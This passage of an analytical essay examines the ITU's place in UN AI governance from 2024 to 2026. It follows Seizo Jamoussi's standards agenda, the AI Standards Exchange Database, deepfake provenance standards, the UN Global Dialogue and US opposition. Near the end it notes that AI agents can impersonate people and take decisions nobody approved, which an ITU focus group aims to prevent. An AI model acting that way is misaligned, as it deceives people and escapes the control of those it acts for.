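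The preamble cites two General Assembly resolutions on AI but not the Advisory Body or the Compact, which was then a month old. In a press release midway through the assembly, however, ITU (2024) presented its AI work as a response to the Compact and noted similar calls by the Advisory Body. The release quotes Bogdan-Martin and Onoe but not Jamoussi.

No statement by Jamoussi on the Advisory Body has been found. His clearest statement on the Compact came in July 2025, when he launched a database of AI standards. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), he said the database was meant to "meet the call to action" in the Compact, and he cited its articles 58 to 60 together with Resolution 101. The site's summary attributes this reference to Gill, but in the transcript Jamoussi makes it. The passage on the Compact in Zheng's article about Zurich is the ITU writer's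 own and not a statement by Jamoussi.

Jamoussi treated the Compact as a mandate for standards work. He did not comment on the scientific panel or the dialogue. Resolution 101 is a less natural basis for the database, which also covers fields such as health.

### Attendance and influence

The share of proposals backed by developing countries that were approved in New Delhi is a better measure of their influence than attendance. According to the Internet Society's list, the African group backed five proposals for new resolutions, and the assembly approved three. It approved four of the six backed by the Arab group and five of the seven backed by the Asia-Pacific group. On these small numbers, African and Arab states did about as well as others.

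One of the successes directly supports Jamoussi's argument, because countries with experience of M-PESA and similar services put their own subject on the agenda. African and Arab states and India obtained a resolution on digital public infrastructure, which includes digital identity and payment systems. The resolution calls for the study groups to collect existing work and develop standards, and for the bureau to identify gaps.

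African and Arab states were less successful when they challenged established interests. They wanted a resolution on "over-the-top" services, such as calling and messaging apps that run over operators' networks, but the assembly agreed only to workshops. An African proposal on satellite internet led to a study of where the ITU's work overlaps with the work of others.

Resolutions also set only the broad direction. The Internet Society describes the work that follows as "contribution-driven", which favours members with the resources to write proposals all year round. In May 2025, for example, China's industry ministry (MIIT) and two large companies, China Telecom and ZTE, submitted a proposal on carrying out Resolution 101, listed as *Coordinated implementation of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies* (2025). The number of proposals and draft texts from developing countries would be a better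 measure of the gap, but Jamoussi gave no such figures in these interviews.

Jamoussi can fairly reply that attendance comes first, since nobody can object to a draft they have never seen. Still, Mujica was right to say at the May panel that inviting developing countries is not enough. Digital Watch's transcript labels Mujica, not Jamoussi, as the speaker of that remark and of the one about producing a standard in two weeks.

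### Governments, companies and human rights

Including more countries does not necessarily mean better protection for their people. A government that wants to monitor its citizens can promote standards that make monitoring easier, and so can the companies that sell the equipment. ITU's *The impact of technical standards on human rights* cites the UN human rights office's point that standards reflect the interests and values of those who help write them. Careless standards can weaken encryption and privacy, according to *Internet standards and human rights* (2023), a session proposal for the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The proposal adds that human rights experts often lack the money, the technical knowledge or a formal way to take part.

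The AI standards roundtable of 30 May 2024 shows who tends to be present. Jamoussi chaired it with Ahmed Riad, a senior director at Huawei. The speakers came from five companies (including Huawei, Nokia and Cisco), four governments, two Chinese institutions, standards bodies and UN agencies. The list includes no human rights group or African government. The roundtable was a discussion, so it is only indirect evidence of who writes the standards.

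The ITU has a partial answer. In 2024 it organised a panel on the subject with ISO, the UN human rights office and the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network. According to CADE's *Trust in Tech*, participants wanted human rights built into technical standards and civil society involved in writing them. Some of the ITU's events are also more open than the roundtable. The workshop on deepfakes the next day included Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, alongside Microsoft and Adobe. In Digital Watch's *Global telecommunication and AI standards development for all* (2024), Jamoussi named Gregory among the workshop's participants and said that deepfakes "cannot be governed without international standards".

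Wider membership can make it harder for one company or a few rich states to dominate, particularly when decisions need consensus. It does less to protect people from their own government. In his two interviews before the assembly, Jamoussi mentioned governments, industry, universities, small companies, women and young people, but not human rights or civil society groups. He therefore leaves most of this objection unanswered.

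### New UN bodies or existing ones

Every new forum also draws on the same few experts, and a ministry with two AI specialists cannot send them to every meeting. Existing organisations have wide membership. At the 2025 panel, the IEEE's president said it had 500,000 members in 190 countries, and ISO's president said a third of the members of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI came from developing countries. Internet standards are also developed outside the UN. IETF's *UN report calls for new era for digital governance* describes the ITU as multilateral and the IETF, which writes many of the internet's core protocols, as multistakeholder.

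The Advisory Body replied that none of the existing initiatives was both global and comprehensive, and that each UN agency covered only its own field. It wanted the new office to be small and partly staffed from existing agencies. It reserved a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and enforce, for a time when the risks might become more acute. Artigas said the aim was to decide who should meet to solve a problem, without taking over the agencies' work.

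That reply is more convincing for the scientific panel and the dialogue than for standards, where the ITU, ISO and IEC already had a way to cooperate. They could keep a register of standards themselves, and by October 2024 they were working on one. But the standards exchange was also supposed to evaluate standards and how they are created, which is harder to leave to the organisations that write them.

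Jamoussi's position is closer to the objection than to the Advisory Body's plan. In Zurich, as in May, he said of AI that "we have deep experience to build on", and his remedies would bring more people into the existing process. Gill, however, told the 2025 panel that the typical standards cycle was "not fit for purpose" for AI and had to become more agile. Including more countries may make that harder, because each new participant can raise objections that the experts then have to resolve.

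## From an ITU event to a UN Global Dialogue, 2025 and 2026

The ITU held its second day on AI governance in Geneva on 10 July 2025 and called it the AI Governance Dialogue. The 2024 day came just before the AI for Good summit, but the Dialogue took place on the summit's third day, in the same exhibition centre. The ITU organised it with 53 other UN bodies. Two government officials co-chaired it: Majed Al Mesmar, head of the telecommunications regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, who had led France's work on the AI Action Summit in Paris that February.

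### The 2025 Dialogue and its statement

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), Lamanauskas welcomed over 9,000 people, compared with 1,500 the year before, and said that 76% came from developing countries. He seems to have counted everyone in the exhibition centre. ITU (2025) gives a total of just over 11,000 for the whole week, including a separate UN event on the information society in the neighbouring halls. Two of his other figures make a better comparison, with ministers and regulators rising from about 70 to over 100, while the working session for invited experts and policymakers grew only slightly, from 200 to 220 people.

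Al Mesmar promised "concrete recommendations" at the opening. The result was the two-page *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), which makes ten points. Several repeat themes from 2024, such as moving from principles to practice and giving every country a say. In more specific points, the co-chairs wanted governments to consider AI's use of energy and water, and wrote that governing computing power and large models becomes more important as models improve. They also called technical standards, benchmarks and audit protocols "foundational" for safe AI.

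The statement does not assign any of the ten points to a particular government or agency, or set a deadline. It is the co-chairs' summary of the discussion, not a text that governments negotiated, so ITU's *Building the AI future for all* (2025) goes too far in saying that the Dialogue "defined practical priorities". The format had one advantage over 2024, which was that two named officials backed the result. But the 2025 statement records no disagreement, whereas ITU's 2024 report recorded that participants disagreed about whether AI needed a new international agency.

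### The standards database

The next morning Jamoussi launched the AI Standards Exchange Database at a panel he moderated. The website lets users search over 700 AI standards and technical reports, both published and in development, from the ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and IETF. They can filter the results by industry and by how the AI is used. The UK's AI Standards Hub is a partner. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Jamoussi demonstrated a search on health that returned three IEEE standards. He called the project "a real fast-track operation" because the organisations had begun work on it only nine months earlier, around the time of the New Delhi assembly.

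The standards exchange that the Advisory Body proposed in 2024 was more ambitious than the database, because outsiders were also to help judge the quality of standards. The database lists standards and makes gaps easier to see. But as Jamoussi described it, a steering committee of only the contributing standards organisations would run it, and he mentioned no review of the standards themselves. A regulator can use the database to find a standard on bias, but still has to work out whether the standard is any good and whether anyone follows it.

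Gill, the UN's technology envoy, raised this problem on the panel. He said that the growing number of standards often confused governments and companies, and that some might overlap or be unfit for purpose. He wanted regular meetings on how standards work in practice, and links to the UN's planned scientific panel and policy dialogue. However, he said that "centralization will not help", because nobody yet knows all the directions the field will take. He was therefore asking for a more open version of the existing arrangement, and Jamoussi's database is compatible with that.

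Metzger of the IEC called the database a stepping stone and said that standards organisations would be judged by their real effects. (The transcript labels this speaker as Paul Gaskell, a British official, but Jamoussi had just called on Metzger, and the speaker mentions sitting next to Paul.) Gaskell said that users of a similar British database had found it helpful for learning about AI standards. This is modest evidence in the database's favour, and it comes from a government that helps to run the British one. It concerns awareness of standards, not the safety of AI systems.

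The database had grown to over 900 items by June 2026, according to slides by Jamoussi (2026), *ITU & the AI for Good Summit journey*. *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026) lists two further contributors, the standards organisations ETSI and TTA. The ITU, ISO and IEC also held a summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, which Jamoussi had promoted on the panel. It drew over 300 participants from 65 countries, far fewer than the Geneva events. The three organisations issued a joint statement there. ITU's account of it describes respect for human rights as crucial for standards, a subject Jamoussi had not raised in his interviews the year before.

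### Deepfakes, trust and the job of a standard

Jamoussi's remarks on deepfakes in July 2025 are the clearest example of the role he sees for standards. He told Reuters that trust in social media had fallen because "people don't know what's true and what's fake", though he did not cite a survey (Le Poidevin, *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes*). The ITU was developing standards for video watermarks, which would embed data such as the creator's identity and the time of recording.

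A standard like this specifies what information travels with a video and how other software can read it. For the standard to be useful, a camera or editing program has to write this information into the file, social media platforms have to preserve it, and viewers have to be able to see it. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe told Reuters that viewers often couldn't see it, and that more of the places where people look at content needed to show where it came from. The ITU recommended that platforms verify images and videos before sharing them, but only a government can require them to.

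Jamoussi described the same division of labour in a press release that EEJournal published as *AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration launches two papers* (2025). He said standards for verifying media would give governments the "technical tools" they need to act together internationally. One of the two papers surveys existing standards, and the other is guidance for policymakers on using them in regulation. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an outside group whose standard OpenAI was already using in 2024, worked with the three official bodies on both papers.

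Farzaneh Badiei, who runs the research firm Digital Medusa, told Reuters that a patchwork of standards and solutions can make harmful deepfakes more effective, which supports Jamoussi's argument. She also pointed out that no single international watchdog focuses on detecting manipulated material, and a standard does not fill that gap. Recording a creator's identity in a file also poses a privacy risk, since it could expose someone who films police violence. The human rights group WITNESS took part in the papers, but Jamoussi did not mention this risk in either statement.

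He applied the same reasoning to other fields on the RegulatingAI podcast, probably recorded earlier in 2025. According to Mukherjee's article on the episode, he talked about Rwandan coding academies that build diagnostic tools for places with few doctors, and about AI that helps farmers detect crop diseases. The ITU and the World Meteorological Organization were working on standards for tools that predict natural hazards. In all these cases, the standard is supposed to make a tool reliable enough to use in other countries. He also said that low-income countries lack data centres, and that the ITU offers their start-ups cloud services and pitch competitions.

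Mukherjee mostly paraphrases Jamoussi and is enthusiastic about the programme, so the article is a weak guide to his exact views. It ends with his statement that humanity's values must guide AI. He does not appear to have said who should decide when those values conflict, for example when one government considers a report disinformation and another considers it journalism. The article also does not report any call for binding rules or new UN powers. Bogdan-Martin went further that month, saying in AFP's *Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation* (2025) that the world urgently needed a global approach to regulating AI. No similar statement by Jamoussi has been found.

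### Resolution 79/325 and the first Global Dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the two bodies promised in the Global Digital Compact. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments, companies and the UN. They were chosen from over 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. In a preliminary report shortly before the Dialogue, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

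The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others exchange experience and discuss international cooperation. It cannot make rules or check whether anyone follows them. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, overlapping with the start of the AI for Good summit. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) puts attendance at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. The topics included the effects of AI on society, help for developing countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

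The organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building skills and capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. People chose whether to send a submission, so these rankings do not measure world opinion, but they help explain why Jamoussi's programme suits the ITU's member states. It offers training courses, start-up competitions and help with standards, which many governments say they want most. These do less to address the concerns of people who are mainly worried about safety.

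In *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Bogdan-Martin was proud of how quickly the UN had acted. She noted that a decade passed between the internet's arrival in homes and the first UN summit on it, compared with about three years for generative AI. The comparison is fair for the time it took to convene a meeting, but it is a weaker guide to how soon any safeguards will follow. AI has also been changing much faster than the early internet did.

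### Whether the ITU's part grew or shrank

The ITU had organised the governance days of 2024 and 2025 as part of its own summit. The Global Dialogue belongs to the General Assembly, so its mandate comes from all the UN's member states. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, chaired the first session. The ITU, UNESCO, the Secretary-General's office and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill leads, formed a joint secretariat to support them.

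The ITU and UNESCO had the leading role in that secretariat, but only as coordinators of the first session. ITU officials emphasise this role. In *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said the ITU was "proud to co-coordinate" the event. eTrade for all's notice for the summit, *AI for Good Global Summit*, says the Secretary-General would host the Dialogue "with ITU's support". The next session is in New York in May 2027, away from the ITU's headquarters and its summit.

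On balance, the ITU's role has shrunk. It used to run the UN's most visible meeting on AI governance, and now it is one of four offices supporting a meeting that others lead. But it also gained something, because the new forum has a mandate from every member state, which the ITU's own events never had. The Dialogue also brought thousands of officials and experts to Geneva in the same week as the summit.

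AI policy was one of 14 themes at the 2026 summit. ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) described the summit and the accompanying forum on the information society as building on the Dialogue by connecting principles with practice. This is close to the division of labour Jamoussi has favoured since 2024, in which governments discuss aims elsewhere and the standards bodies supply the tools.

### What Jamoussi said in 2026

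ITU's profile of Jamoussi lists him for 21 sessions at the summit between 7 and 10 July 2026. Some overlap, including three at the same time on the morning of 8 July, so he cannot have attended all of them in full. The profile does not list him for the Global Dialogue. No record has been found of his remarks at these sessions or at the three AI for Good events in October for which he was also listed.

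The slides he presented on 29 June at an event on optical networks in Montreal are therefore the best evidence of his view that summer. One shows the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the forum on the information society side by side, with instructions for registering. Another marks the Dialogue on a chart headed "AI for Good Growth". He presented the Dialogue as part of a busy week in Geneva and a milestone for his own programme, and the slides contain no comment on what it should achieve.

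They also show who could attend the summit and at what price. Governments, UN staff, accredited journalists and NGOs, and people under 18 got in free. Anyone else could buy a pass for 50, 890 or 4,900 Swiss francs, with discounts for ITU members. The cheapest pass makes the summit fairly accessible to people who live near Geneva, but a researcher from Nairobi without an accredited organisation would also have to pay for a flight and a hotel. The most expensive pass gives companies an advantage.

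Jamoussi sorted the ITU's AI work into three pillars: standards and policy, solutions and knowledge, and skills and capacity. Seven months earlier, *ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T)* (Restivo, 2025), a presentation by a colleague in his bureau, had used four headings, including "AI Governance". The new wording is probably the ITU's and not his, since the ITU's report to its Council presents the three pillars as the result of an inventory of the agency's AI work, and several of the two speakers' slides are nearly identical. Still, the change fits a bureau that leaves the word "governance" to others and concentrates on standards.

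### The ITU's own initiatives and the Doha conference

Just before the Dialogue, the ITU started its own high-level body, the AI for Good Global Commission. It began on 2 July 2026 with more than 40 founding members, including heads of state, company chiefs and senior UN officials, according to Digital Pakistan. Rwanda's President Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, are its co-chairs, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. At their first meeting, the members called for urgent action on trust and access to AI, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

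The commission may help the ITU attract attention and money. It has an obvious weakness as a form of governance, because one of its two leaders runs a company that sells AI products. Unlike the Global Dialogue, it does not give every country a seat.

The other initiative, a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, is closer to the ITU's expertise. ITU (2026) announced it on 9 July 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as booking appointments or running part of a business process. Constantin (2026) explains in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that they can also impersonate people and take decisions that nobody approved. The group is to develop ways of recognising an agent, keeping it within set limits and holding it accountable to the person it acts for.

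Onoe said that automated traffic now makes up more than half of all internet traffic, and that standards have to keep pace with agents. The figure overstates the role of agents, since automated traffic also includes search engines' crawlers and simple bots. His concern is still reasonable, because an agent that books a flight has to deal with the systems of an airline and a bank, perhaps in different countries, and all of them need the same way of checking whom it represents. The ITU has solved similar problems for telephone networks. But a focus group only does the preparatory work for a standard, and companies are already using agents widely.

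According to Gibson, the 179 states at the Doha conference in November 2026 reached a consensus covering AI, networks and space communications. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) adds that they adopted the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration. CircleID reports that the governments agreed to advance AI standards. This agreement gives Jamoussi's bureau a clear reason to continue its work. The outcome of the American proposal on AI is still unknown.

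### US opposition and the crowded field of forums

UN officials often describe the organisation as a table with a seat for every country. Both Gill and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, used this image when the Global Dialogue opened. Jamoussi gave a more practical description on the 2025 panel, saying that standards organisations provide "a platform" while thousands of experts do the hard work.

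The most important objection comes from the United States. Two months after the Dialogue, Trump dismissed international control as a "globalist scheme". This misdescribes the Dialogue, which controls nothing. It has more force against what might come later, because the Advisory Body had left open the possibility of a UN institution with powers to monitor and enforce. The opposition also matters in practice because many of the leading AI developers are American, and other countries' agreements cannot bind those companies outside those countries' own markets.

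The US government has not turned against the ITU as a whole. It sponsored Bogdan-Martin for a second term, which she won unopposed in Doha with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Jamoussi's slides list an American pavilion at the 2026 summit and speakers from Microsoft and Amazon. The US seems to think the ITU may write technical standards and hold trade shows but should stay out of policy. Jamoussi could do most of his work within those limits, but they would cause him trouble where a standard involves a political choice, such as how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system. No public comment from him on the American position could be found.

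A different objection is that the UN is adding to a crowded field. In 2025, Gill complained about overlapping standards. Tammsaar made a broader complaint before the Global Dialogue, calling the global AI landscape "very, very fragmented" in ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*. He saw this as a reason for a UN forum, because without one "there is no place where all this would come together". He wanted a "Dialogue of the dialogues", in which people from the existing forums would compare their work. López added that governments could not govern AI alone and needed to talk to the others already working on it.

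This is a good argument for one meeting that connects the others, but it would be more convincing if the UN were better connected internally. On the second day of the Dialogue, UN agencies presented a survey of their own efforts to help countries with AI. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, they had found 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of them, about one in seven, involved more than one body. The agencies have put the initiatives into a searchable online hub, so a ministry can at least see what is available.

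On the same day, a moderator asked how the Dialogue could strengthen cooperation without creating more fragmentation. One panellist answered that it should build on two decades of internet governance, use international human rights law as a common framework, and set priorities by listening to the communities that face the highest risks. Jamoussi also argues for building on existing experience, but he says little in public about human rights law or the communities most at risk.
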